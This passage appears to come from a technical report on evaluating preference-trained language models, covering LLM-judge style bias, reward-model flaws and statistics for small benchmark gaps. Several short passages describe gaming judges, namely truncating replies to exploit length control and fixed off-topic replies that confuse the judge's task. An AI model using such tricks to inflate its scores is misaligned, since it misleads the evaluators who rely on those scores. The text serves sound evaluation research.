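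Deliberate manipulation is also possible. Dubois and colleagues cut a GPT-4 model's replies to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short replies almost always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. The released version includes a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which reduced the score to 12.2%. An evaluator who sees a controlled rate far above the raw one should read some replies before trusting it.

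### Settings to fix and report

| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
| Judge | The exact dated version and the full prompt |
| Baseline | The exact version, with its saved replies |
| Order | Whether the judge saw both orders, and how reversals count |
| Decoding | Temperature and length limit for the tested model, and temperature for the judge |
| Reply length | Average length for the tested model and the baseline, with raw and controlled win rates |
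| Math references | Who or what wrote the reference answers, and who checked them |

A product name such as "GPT-4o" doesn't identify which version of a model acted as judge, because the provider can assign the same name to a new version. Soumik used several such names and acknowledges that this makes his results harder to reproduce.

Temperature controls how randomly the judge picks each token. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. The evaluator should therefore set the judge's temperature to 0 where the provider allows it.

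Some judge outputs will contain no readable verdict. In 2023, this happened in 22.5% of Vicuna-13B's outputs with the standard prompt, and even GPT-4o's results in Soumik's swapped test add up to 391 verdicts instead of 400. The report should state how many verdicts are missing, because dropping them without saying so can favor one model.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, describes its judging setup in one paragraph. GPT-5.1, run at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, judged every pair in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. GPT-5.1 had also written all the replies, so a preference for its own writing should not have favored either side, but a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rescored a sample as a check. A comparison of preference-trained models would also need to report reply lengths.

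## What judged scores reward beyond correctness

Even when the judge, the baseline and the order of the replies are fixed, a win rate can reflect tone, layout and thoroughness as well as correctness, because the judge reads the whole reply. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue that style counts for far more than correctness. They offer four kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others: deliberately damaged replies, the judge's ratings on separate criteria, scores before and after DPO, and correlations between benchmarks.

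### Damaging replies on purpose

Feuer and colleagues made four damaged versions of every reply from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that did well on Arena-Hard, each with one kind of flaw, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the repetitive, compressed and sarcastic versions, with instructions not to change any factual claims. For the fourth version, the researchers edited each reply themselves to make one important fact wrong.

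| Change to every reply | Loss of score (%) | What would remain of a 40% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8 | 36.8 |
| One wrong fact | 13 | 34.8 |
| Compression | 63 | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96 | 1.6 |

They conclude that judges punish unconventional style harshly and are fairly lenient about major factual errors. But the changes they made to the responses differ in size as well as in kind. In their printed example, a user asks for a "dqa" chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files, and the model replies with a plan in five headed sections. The version with a factual error changes only one line, which now recommends formatting the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version has a mocking tone in almost every line. The compressed version keeps all five sections but cuts explanations, such as what each suggested PDF library is for, so a judge could reasonably mark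 it down for missing detail.

The original reply may already have been wrong, because it treats "dqa" as data quality assurance when the user probably meant document question answering. If so, a further mistake does little extra harm.

The experiment shows that this judge often misses a single wrong fact or gives it little weight, which is a problem for anyone who treats the score as evidence of accuracy. It doesn't show how the judge would treat factual errors as extensive as the sarcasm. A fairer test would corrupt one, three and then ten facts per reply and compare the losses. It would also use a stronger judge, since judges differ greatly in how well they recognize correct answers (section 4).

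### Five ratings from one judge call

Feuer and colleagues then rewrote the Arena-Hard prompt so that the judge compared the two replies on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. They ran four judges and calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores.

| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
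| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They read this as evidence that judges implicitly give style the most weight. The design can't establish that, because the judge produces all five ratings and the verdict in one call. An overall preference for one reply can raise every rating it gets, which psychologists call the halo effect.

The prompt's definition of style makes a halo effect a more likely explanation. Under that definition, good style includes varied vocabulary and creativity, and avoids long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. Yet a small model that Feuer and colleagues describe as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite" outscored GPT-4. A judge that applied the definition should have rated that model's style poorly.

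Their own factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind ratings that move together, supports this reading. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, one factor accounted for about 40% of the variance. Completeness, correctness and style were tied to it almost equally, with loadings of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.81. The judge seems to have scored replies on a general impression of quality rather than putting style first, although good replies may really be better in all three ways.

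The choice of models also raises the correlations. The models ranged from one with 125 million parameters to GPT-4, and across such a wide range almost any two measures of quality will correlate. Even so, correctness correlated at 0.88, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that judges almost entirely ignore some criteria.

Language-model judges have shown halo effects in essay scoring. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured these effects as the correlation between a judge's ratings of different traits after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's overall quality. This correlation averaged 0.26. Whether the judges showed more halo than human raters depended on how the researchers calibrated the scores.

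A simple remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does for this reason. The judge then rates correctness without having just given the style a high score, although it still sees the whole reply.

Telling the judge to prioritize accuracy may have less effect. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare fixed replies from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini on 500 Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts, then instructed it to prefer an accurate reply even if the other was more helpful. The score moved by only 0.49 points. The outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, but rerunning the original instructions also changed it on 21.2%.

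This doesn't prove that the judge disregards accuracy. All the prompts concern math or code, so the judge may already have prioritized accuracy, or the two models may be about equally accurate. Comparing a model that gives accurate but plain answers with one that gives polished but error-prone answers would be more revealing.

### DPO's effect on SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench to check judged scores against questions with known answers. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 test items in total, and its three parts cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then tested three Llama 3 8B models, each named after its SFT dataset, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback pairs.

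| Model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO more than doubled Magpie's Arena-Hard score, while its world-knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The other two models also improved on Arena-Hard and scored lower on world knowledge. A developer who reported only Arena-Hard scores would therefore show improvement in all three models and omit the declines in world knowledge.

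Feuer and colleagues summarize the results as a trade of world knowledge for better safety and instruction following. The evidence for the improvements is weaker. None of the changes in instruction-following scores exceeds the margin of error of about 3.5 points on each score, and UltraChat's score fell. On safety, only Magpie's score improved by much.

UltraChat's figures also vary between tables. Its Arena-Hard score before DPO is 9.2 in one table and 4.36 in another, so DPO added either 4.6 or 9.4 points. Its safety score after DPO is 48.5 in one and 46.8 in the other, so DPO either raised the score slightly or lowered it slightly.

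No method improved every measure, and the trade-off depended on the method. Starting from the UltraChat model, ORPO raised the Arena-Hard score to 11.5 and world knowledge slightly, to 23.6, but lowered safety by almost five points. IPO had the highest Arena-Hard score of the five methods, 15.7, but the lowest world-knowledge score, 21.3.

The "world knowledge" score that fell has a misleading name. Just over half of the 22,550 questions behind it come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and another 30% come from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The rest include math and coding problems. A lower score could therefore reflect weaker reasoning or a change of answer format, as with the GSM8K falls in section 3. Format can matter a great deal. On LiveBench, which supplies some of the questions, one Mistral model's average ranged from 3.8 to 14.1 depending on the chat template.

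Across the SFT datasets tested, dataset size was the best predictor of all three SOS-Bench scores, but not of the Arena-Hard score. Large general datasets usually beat specialized ones, even on the subjects those specialized datasets cover. A model trained on 400,000 examples from MetaMath, a math dataset, scored 3.3% on math, compared with 13.8% for Llama 3 Instruct. A model trained on another math dataset, Numina-CoT, scored 13.0%, which is well within the margin of error of Llama 3 Instruct's score. The datasets differ in content and quality as well as size, so the comparison doesn't fully support the advice to collect more data.

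### Honesty and world knowledge

Feuer and colleagues present SOS-Bench as a measure of alignment, using the common formula that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. They count one model as more honest than another if and only if it does better on world knowledge. They admit that honesty involves more than knowledge, but argue that a model can't be truthful without it.

Knowledge helps a model tell the truth, but honesty also depends on whether the model deceives and whether it admits what it doesn't know. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and confidently invents the other 40 answers, while model B answers 50 correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest. A scores higher on accuracy, but most people would call B more honest because it made no false claims.

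So a drop in world-knowledge scores is a reason to worry about a model's accuracy, and perhaps its reasoning, but it doesn't show that DPO made the model less honest. To test honesty, an evaluator would have to ask questions on which the model's knowledge is already established and check whether its replies match that knowledge.

### How strongly the benchmarks correlate

Feuer and colleagues write in their abstract that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. As part of their evidence, they compare eight leading models on two collections of exact-answer benchmarks, HELM and LiveBench, and two preference benchmarks, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena.

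With only eight models, each correlation is very uncertain. Fisher's method gives an approximate interval by converting the correlation $r$ to

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

where $n$ is the number of models. For $r=0.65$ and $n=8$, $z$ is 0.775 and the standard error is 0.447. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.101 to 1.652, which converts back to correlations from −0.10 to 0.93. The table applies the same calculation to all six pairs.

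| Pair | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The highest correlations are between benchmarks of the same kind, as Feuer and colleagues would expect. But all the correlations are positive, and the four between the two kinds are consistent with anything from almost no relation to a very close one, so it is too strong to say that the two kinds "do not correlate".

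Choosing only leading models probably lowers the figures further, because when models are close in ability, small quirks determine their order. By contrast, AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena reached 0.98 across 38 models of very different strength (Section 4).

Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians, and found that the ranking of models changed little. They infer that judge scores depend only modestly on subject. That may be right, but models that are better at programming are often better at history too, so even a perfect judge might rank them similarly on both sets of questions.

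### People care about style too

Judged benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard can be defended for rewarding more than correctness, because they try to predict which reply people would prefer, and people prefer replies that are clear, polite and well organized. Few users want a chatbot that jeers at them, as the sarcastic replies do, so a judge that ignored tone would be a poor stand-in for a human reader.

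The defense works only if judges favor style about as much as people do. Soumik tested this with pairs that had the same content, once in plain prose and once in markdown. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of his five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the human rate.

The human figure comes from only thirty pairs and two annotators, so it could easily be ten points off, but an error of that size wouldn't explain a judge at 97%. Some judges therefore reward formatting more than human preferences justify, and a developer can raise a model's score by adding bullet points that readers don't particularly want.

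Even an accurate prediction of human preferences has limited use, because voters in a blind comparison may not know the answer to their own question and can reward a confident mistake. Their votes are good evidence that people like the replies, but someone still has to check whether the replies are correct.

### Separating style from the rest of the score

The length-controlled win rate in section 4 removes part of the effect of length. A broader method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added four features to the regression behind its rankings: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The model predicts the probability that reply $A$ beats reply $B$:

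$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k d_k\Big),\qquad d_k=\text{normalize}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in reply $A$, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the replies have 20 and 40 tokens ($20/60=0.33$) than when they have 500 and 520 ($20/1020=0.02$). The normalization then puts the features on a common scale. The controlled ranking uses only the $\beta$ values.

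Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and one reply is longer by one unit of normalized length, the longer reply has a $\sigma(0.249)$, or 56%, chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long replies tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then included some of the effect of length. Correcting for one feature alone can therefore give a wrong estimate of its effect.

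The correction moved some models a long way. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. The top model stayed first. (LMSYS also lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed at sixth.)

LMSYS acknowledges that its style-control regression may count some real quality as style and subtract it, because the data are observational and good content can make a reply longer. Writing out the steps of a reasoning problem, for example, adds length and also makes a correct answer more likely.

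There is also no obvious place to stop adding features. The newsletter Interconnects, in *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, links GPT-4o-mini's success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its distinctive lists and line breaks, but also to Claude refusing too many requests. It is debatable whether a refusal is style or substance. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji counts and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They too warn that cheerful replies may be better for other reasons.

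Arena-Hard v2.0 now includes style control in its official set-up, according to Yorke. An evaluator should report scores with and without it. A gain that disappears under style control probably came from the length and formatting of the new replies. If the gain remains, length and formatting don't explain it, but the judge may still have missed errors or responded to a pleasant tone that style control doesn't measure.

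### Training and writing for the judge

A model can learn to write in a style that a judge scores highly without any cheating by its developers. The reward models that label preference pairs often reward the same styles as the judge, so preference optimization strengthens those styles.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores a reward model gave to three statements about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made it wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong statement scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

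In the full benchmark, GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect replies, and each reply appears in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown. The reward model with the best overall result picked the correct reply 89.0% of the time when it had the more elaborate style and 74.7% when the styles matched. When the wrong reply was more elaborate, accuracy fell to 46.6% overall and 28.4% on math, both below the 50% expected from guessing. DPO on labels from such a reward model would often push a model toward a well-presented wrong answer.

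These reward models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test is still worth running on any labeller, since it needs only pairs with known answers and a way to rewrite them.

Judged scores are harder to game with crude tricks than one might expect. Feuer and colleagues added authoritative references to a model's replies, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, often called them unnecessary. Scores fell by 49% when the references were listed at the end and by 48% when they were worked into the text.

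More careful attacks have worked. Dubois and colleagues exploited the length correction by shortening replies that would have lost anyway (Section 4). Other researchers have tried to confuse the judge about its task with fixed replies unrelated to the user's question, and some of these replies have achieved high win rates. Because such replies are useless to any reader, we can learn only about the judge from their win rates.

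An evaluator can take simple steps to guard against replies written to fool the judge. They can read a random sample of wins to find replies that don't answer the question, and clearly separate the replies from the judge's instructions. A second judge from another developer also helps, because text tuned to one judge may fail on another. For math or coding prompts with known answers, having a program check the answers too makes the scores harder to game.

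### Predicting preferences from exact answers

If exact-answer and preference rankings disagree, the tests may have little information in common, or the usual average may discard what they share. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried to find out which by giving some exact-answer questions more weight than others.

An ordinary benchmark average counts every question equally. Their method, BenchAlign, gives question $m$ a weight $w_m$, so model $i$ gets the score

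$$s_i=\sum_m w_m x_{i,m},$$

where $x_{i,m}$ is its result on that question. The method then takes pairs of models in which model $i$ ranks above model $j$ on the target preference, and adjusts the weights to reduce $\log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$. This loss is large when the scores put the pair in the wrong order.

Suppose three questions have weights of 2.0, 0.1 and −0.5. Model A answers only the first correctly and scores 2.0. Model B answers only the other two correctly and scores −0.4. B has the higher ordinary average, but the weighted score ranks A first. The formula allows negative weights, so a correct answer can lower a model's predicted rank.

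Gutierrez and colleagues used results from over 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and math problems. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. To get the target ranking, they used reward models to score the same models' replies to IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions that they left out of the reweighting. The table gives Spearman correlations with the target ranking for models above 70 billion parameters.

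| Target ranking | Ordinary average | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, helpfulness | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ArmoRM, honesty | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| DPA, honesty | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| GPT2, helpfulness | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

(ArmoRM, DPA and GPT2 are the names of the reward models.)

Squaring a correlation gives a rough measure of shared variation in the ranks. For ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking, the shared variation is about 2% for the ordinary average, 24% for the best single task and 50% for the reweighted questions. The exact answers therefore contain much more information about preferences than their average does, though about half the variation remains unexplained. For GPT2 the figure is only 11%, so the result depends heavily on whose preferences one predicts.

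The shared information need not be about correctness. Thousands of the models descend from a few base models, and a model's pattern of right and wrong answers might show which family it belongs to or how its developers fine-tuned it. If one family writes in a style that ArmoRM scores highly, questions that identify the family will get large weights. The correlation would be real, but learning to answer those questions wouldn't make a model more helpful.

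The target is also a reward model's ranking rather than a count of human votes. RM-Bench gives reason to suspect that such rankings partly reward length and formatting, so predicting ArmoRM's scores well may partly mean predicting which models write the longest replies.

The method needs a lot of data to substitute for judged benchmarks in practice. Gutierrez and colleagues needed around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to get good results when they didn't know which ones to choose. Some groups of 20 or fewer models worked about as well, but the researchers could find those groups only by trying many and checking the results. Selecting informative questions worked better, and 1,500 were enough to match the full set.

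They acknowledge that learning the weights requires a reliable preference ranking, and anyone who has one may not need another benchmark. Their experiment also ranks thousands of different models, whereas a developer usually wants to compare one model before and after training. DPO can change a model's tone and layout while leaving most of its exact answers the same, and no choice of weights can reveal a change that doesn't affect those answers.

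## Deciding whether a small gap between two models is real

Testing a model before and after preference optimization often reveals a gap of only a point or two. The gap might have been different, or absent, if the benchmark had contained other questions or the models had written their replies again. Repeating the training adds more variation, which section 7 covers. For two trained models, a few simple formulas show how far the gap could move by chance.

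### Where the noise comes from

GSM8K's 1,319 test questions are a sample of many possible grade-school math problems, and another sample might have suited one of the models better. A model that samples its tokens can also write a different reply each time it answers the same question. On a judged benchmark, the judge may give different verdicts on the same reply.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures the first two of these sources and calls them data noise and prediction noise. Let $A$ be 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, $x$ a randomly chosen question, and $\epsilon$ the random draws behind the reply. The total variance is then the sum of two parts:

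$$\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction}}$$

Two models can both average 50% and have a total variance of 0.25, but have different sources of noise. At one extreme, a model always solves the same half of the questions and always fails the other half, so all its noise comes from the choice of questions. At the other extreme, a model has a 50% chance on every question, so all its noise comes from its replies.

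Rerunning a test on the same questions measures only prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. In one of Wang's examples, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if each model always gave the same answer to a given question, a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5. Greedy decoding or a fixed random seed therefore makes a gap repeatable on the same questions, but doesn't show that it would hold on new ones.

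Yorke reran GPT-4.1 as the judge on the same 500 pairs of replies, and the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. This is the best evidence in the earlier sections of how much a judge varies between runs. If every change were a full swing between a win and a loss, the win rates from two runs would typically differ by about two points. The difference would be smaller if some changes were only partial.

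Suppose a benchmark has $N$ questions, the model writes $K$ replies to each, and the judge scores every reply $J$ times. If $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the variances due to questions, replies and judge, the standard error (SE), meaning the typical chance error of the average score, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{KJ}\right)}.$$

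Only more questions reduce all three terms. Asking the judge again reduces only the last one.

### The standard error of one score

When a model gives one reply to each question and a program marks it right or wrong, the formula becomes very simple. If the model gets a share $p$ of the $N$ questions right,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which already includes both data noise and prediction noise. A score of 80% on GSM8K has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/1319}$, or 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval.

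| Test | Questions | Score (%) | Standard error (pp) | 95% interval (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80 | 1.1 | ±2.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 60 | 1.4 | ±2.8 |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | 164 | 50 | 3.9 | ±7.7 |
| A math contest | 30 | 50 | 9.1 | ±17.9 |

On the math contest, one more solved problem adds 3.3 points, so a lead of two or three problems is weak evidence of anything.

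The formula is also unreliable on small tests. For a model that solves 28 of 30 problems, it gives an interval from 84% to 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that always stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 79% to 98%. Wang cites Bowyer and colleagues, who warn against using the usual normal approximation on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Comparing the models question by question

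A GSM8K score near 80% has a standard error of 1.1 points. If two models with such scores had answered separate sets of questions, the gap between them would have a standard error of $\sqrt2\times1.1$, or about 1.6 points. But both models normally answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by looking at the questions that only one model gets right.

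| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 980 | 80 |
| **A wrong** | 60 | 199 |

Model A scores 1,060 out of 1,319 (80.4%) and model B 1,040 (78.8%). The 980 questions that both got right and the 199 that both got wrong don't affect the gap. If A alone is right on $b$ questions and B alone on $c$, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

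Here the gap is $20/1319$, or 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 3.3 points, so A's lead could be due to chance.

McNemar's test gives the same answer in a different way. If the models were equally good, each of the 140 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either model. An 80–60 split is $20/\sqrt{140}=1.69$ standard deviations from even, and a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time.

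Now suppose A alone were right on 30 questions and B alone on 10. The gap is still 1.5 points, but the interval shrinks to about ±0.9, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell these cases apart, so papers should report the two counts or, better, release both models' results for each question.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares neighboring models on the leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. The first model led the second by 0.91 points, and the two disagreed on 594 questions. The second led the third by 0.86 points, with 1,471 disagreements. Although the gaps are nearly equal, a test would need almost three times as many questions to detect the second gap as reliably as the first.

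An evaluator can use a paired bootstrap for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. A program draws $N$ questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between the models. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the variance formula and the coin-toss test give essentially the same answer on right-or-wrong scores when the test is large enough.

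### Estimating the noise from a published score

Often a reader has only the two headline scores. Wang compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired gap is usually close to that of a single score:

$$\text{SE}(A-B) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A simple model of question difficulty gives the same result. Let $u$ be the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, and suppose that both models have the same $u$ and answer independently. The difference between their scores on that question has variance $2u(1-u)$. Suppose also that $u$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, which is U-shaped, so most questions are either very easy or very hard. The variance then averages to exactly $p(1-p)$ across questions.

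On GSM8K, two models scoring near 80% would therefore have to differ by about 2.2 points before the gap could be distinguished from noise. Wang notes some exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests on which the models do little better than guessing.

The approximation can also greatly overstate the standard error for closely related models, including a model before and after preference optimization. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b disagree on only 52 of the 12,032 questions. Judging by their names, one is an ORPO-trained version of the other. The approximation gives a standard error of 0.42 points, while the actual disagreements give 0.06. When the results for each question are available, it is better to use them.

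### How large a gap a benchmark can detect

A test that finds no significant gap may simply have been too small. Statisticians measure this with power, the probability that a test will detect a real gap of a given size. To detect a true gap $\delta$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a benchmark needs about

$$N^* = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

questions, where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the per-question differences. The 1.96 comes from the significance level. The 0.84 is the extra distance that puts 80% of the possible results above the threshold.

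In the GSM8K example, $\sigma_D$ is 0.325, so detecting a true gap of 1.5 points would take about 3,600 questions. GSM8K has 1,319, which is enough to reliably detect a gap of 2.5 points or more between these two models.

Kotawala applied the formula to five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K and Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. This gave 40 comparisons. Kotawala calls a comparison "unresolved" if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size.

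| Observed gap | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 pp | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 pp | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 pp | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 pp | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 pp | 6 | 0 |

One of the seven closest pairs compares a base model, Llama-3-8B, with its chat-trained version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On ARC-Challenge, the chat-trained model correctly answered 81 questions that the base model missed, and the base model correctly answered 63 that the chat-trained model missed. The gap is 1.5 points, with an interval of about ±2.0, and detecting it reliably would take 4,081 questions. If preference-trained models disagree with their starting models about as often as these two do, the three-point rises on ARC-Challenge in section 3 are probably real, but it is unclear whether the 1.8-point rises are.

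A gap must meet a stricter standard to count as resolved than to count as significant. It must be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The 0.86-point lead on MMLU-Pro mentioned above has a p-value of 0.007, so it is significant by the usual standard, but Kotawala lists it as unresolved. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair of models, the measure adds no information to the p-value. The formula is most useful before a test, when a developer can use it to work out how large a benchmark must be to resolve a gap they would care about.

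Kotawala also warns against a shortcut for calculating how many questions a paired test requires. Suppose two models score 65% and 60%, and their answers have a correlation of 0.3. The shortcut takes a formula that includes the variance of only one model's score, which gives 736 questions, and multiplies the result by $1-0.3$ to account for the pairing, which gives 515. The correct number is 1,028, about twice as many, because the test depends on the variance of the difference between the two scores.

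Statistical power matters just as much when a developer claims that nothing was lost. The hypothetical team in section 2 allowed a GSM8K drop of at most two points. Suppose it observes a one-point drop, with an interval of ±1.8. The drop isn't significant, but the interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.8, so the loss may still exceed the limit. To rule out a two-point loss, the whole interval has to lie above −2, which here requires an observed drop of less than 0.2 points.

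### What averaging several replies gains

If most of the noise comes from the replies, a team can reduce it by averaging over more replies to each question instead of finding new questions. Wang used about 1,000 replies to each question in MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, and found that the prediction part of a gap's standard error was typically about twice the data part. If the data variance is 1 and the prediction variance is 4, the relative standard error with $K$ replies per question is $\sqrt{1+4/K}$.

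| Replies per question | Relative standard error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | – |
| 4 | 1.41 | 37% |
| 16 | 1.12 | 50% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 55% |

Most of the benefit comes early. After sixteen replies, further sampling gains almost nothing, and only more questions would help.

Wang gives the smallest gap on HumanEval that would usually count as significant under each of four designs. Combining pairing with averaging reduces this gap much more than either does alone.

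| Design | Standard error of the gap (pp) | Significant gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one reply | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged replies | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one reply | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged replies | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Averaging can help even more when two models are trained from the same checkpoint. In a comparison of two such training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the data part of the standard error was about a sixth of the prediction part. With one prediction per task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

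The split between prediction noise and data noise depends on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, most of the noise was prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore makes repeated runs more consistent but does little to make a single run a better guide to performance on new questions.

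An evaluator who estimates data noise from a few replies per question has to subtract the prediction noise that remains in each question's average. In a test with five replies per question, Wang found that skipping this correction caused errors of about 70% in the estimated data variance, even with 2,000 questions.

Averaging scores over replies estimates how good one typical reply is, but some products sample many replies and return the most common answer. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and model B has a 90% chance. In such a product, both models approach 100% accuracy, and B's large advantage disappears. The developer also has to decide how large a gap would matter, because with enough replies in the evaluation, even a tiny advantage that holds on every question becomes statistically significant.

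### How much scores vary between runs

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran seven chat models many times at temperature 1.0. The table gives the range of the models' standard deviations.

| Benchmark | Runs per model | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 32 | 0.34–0.70 |
| Arena-Hard | 16 | 0.57–1.82 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 16 | 0.76–2.51 |
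| GSM8K | 128 | 0.56–2.50 |
| HumanEval | 128 | 2.52–4.92 |

MMLU-Redux is a re-checked subset of MMLU. Every run uses the same questions, so these figures leave out data noise. For Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the figures combine variation in the replies with any variation in the judge, and Song and colleagues don't separate the two.

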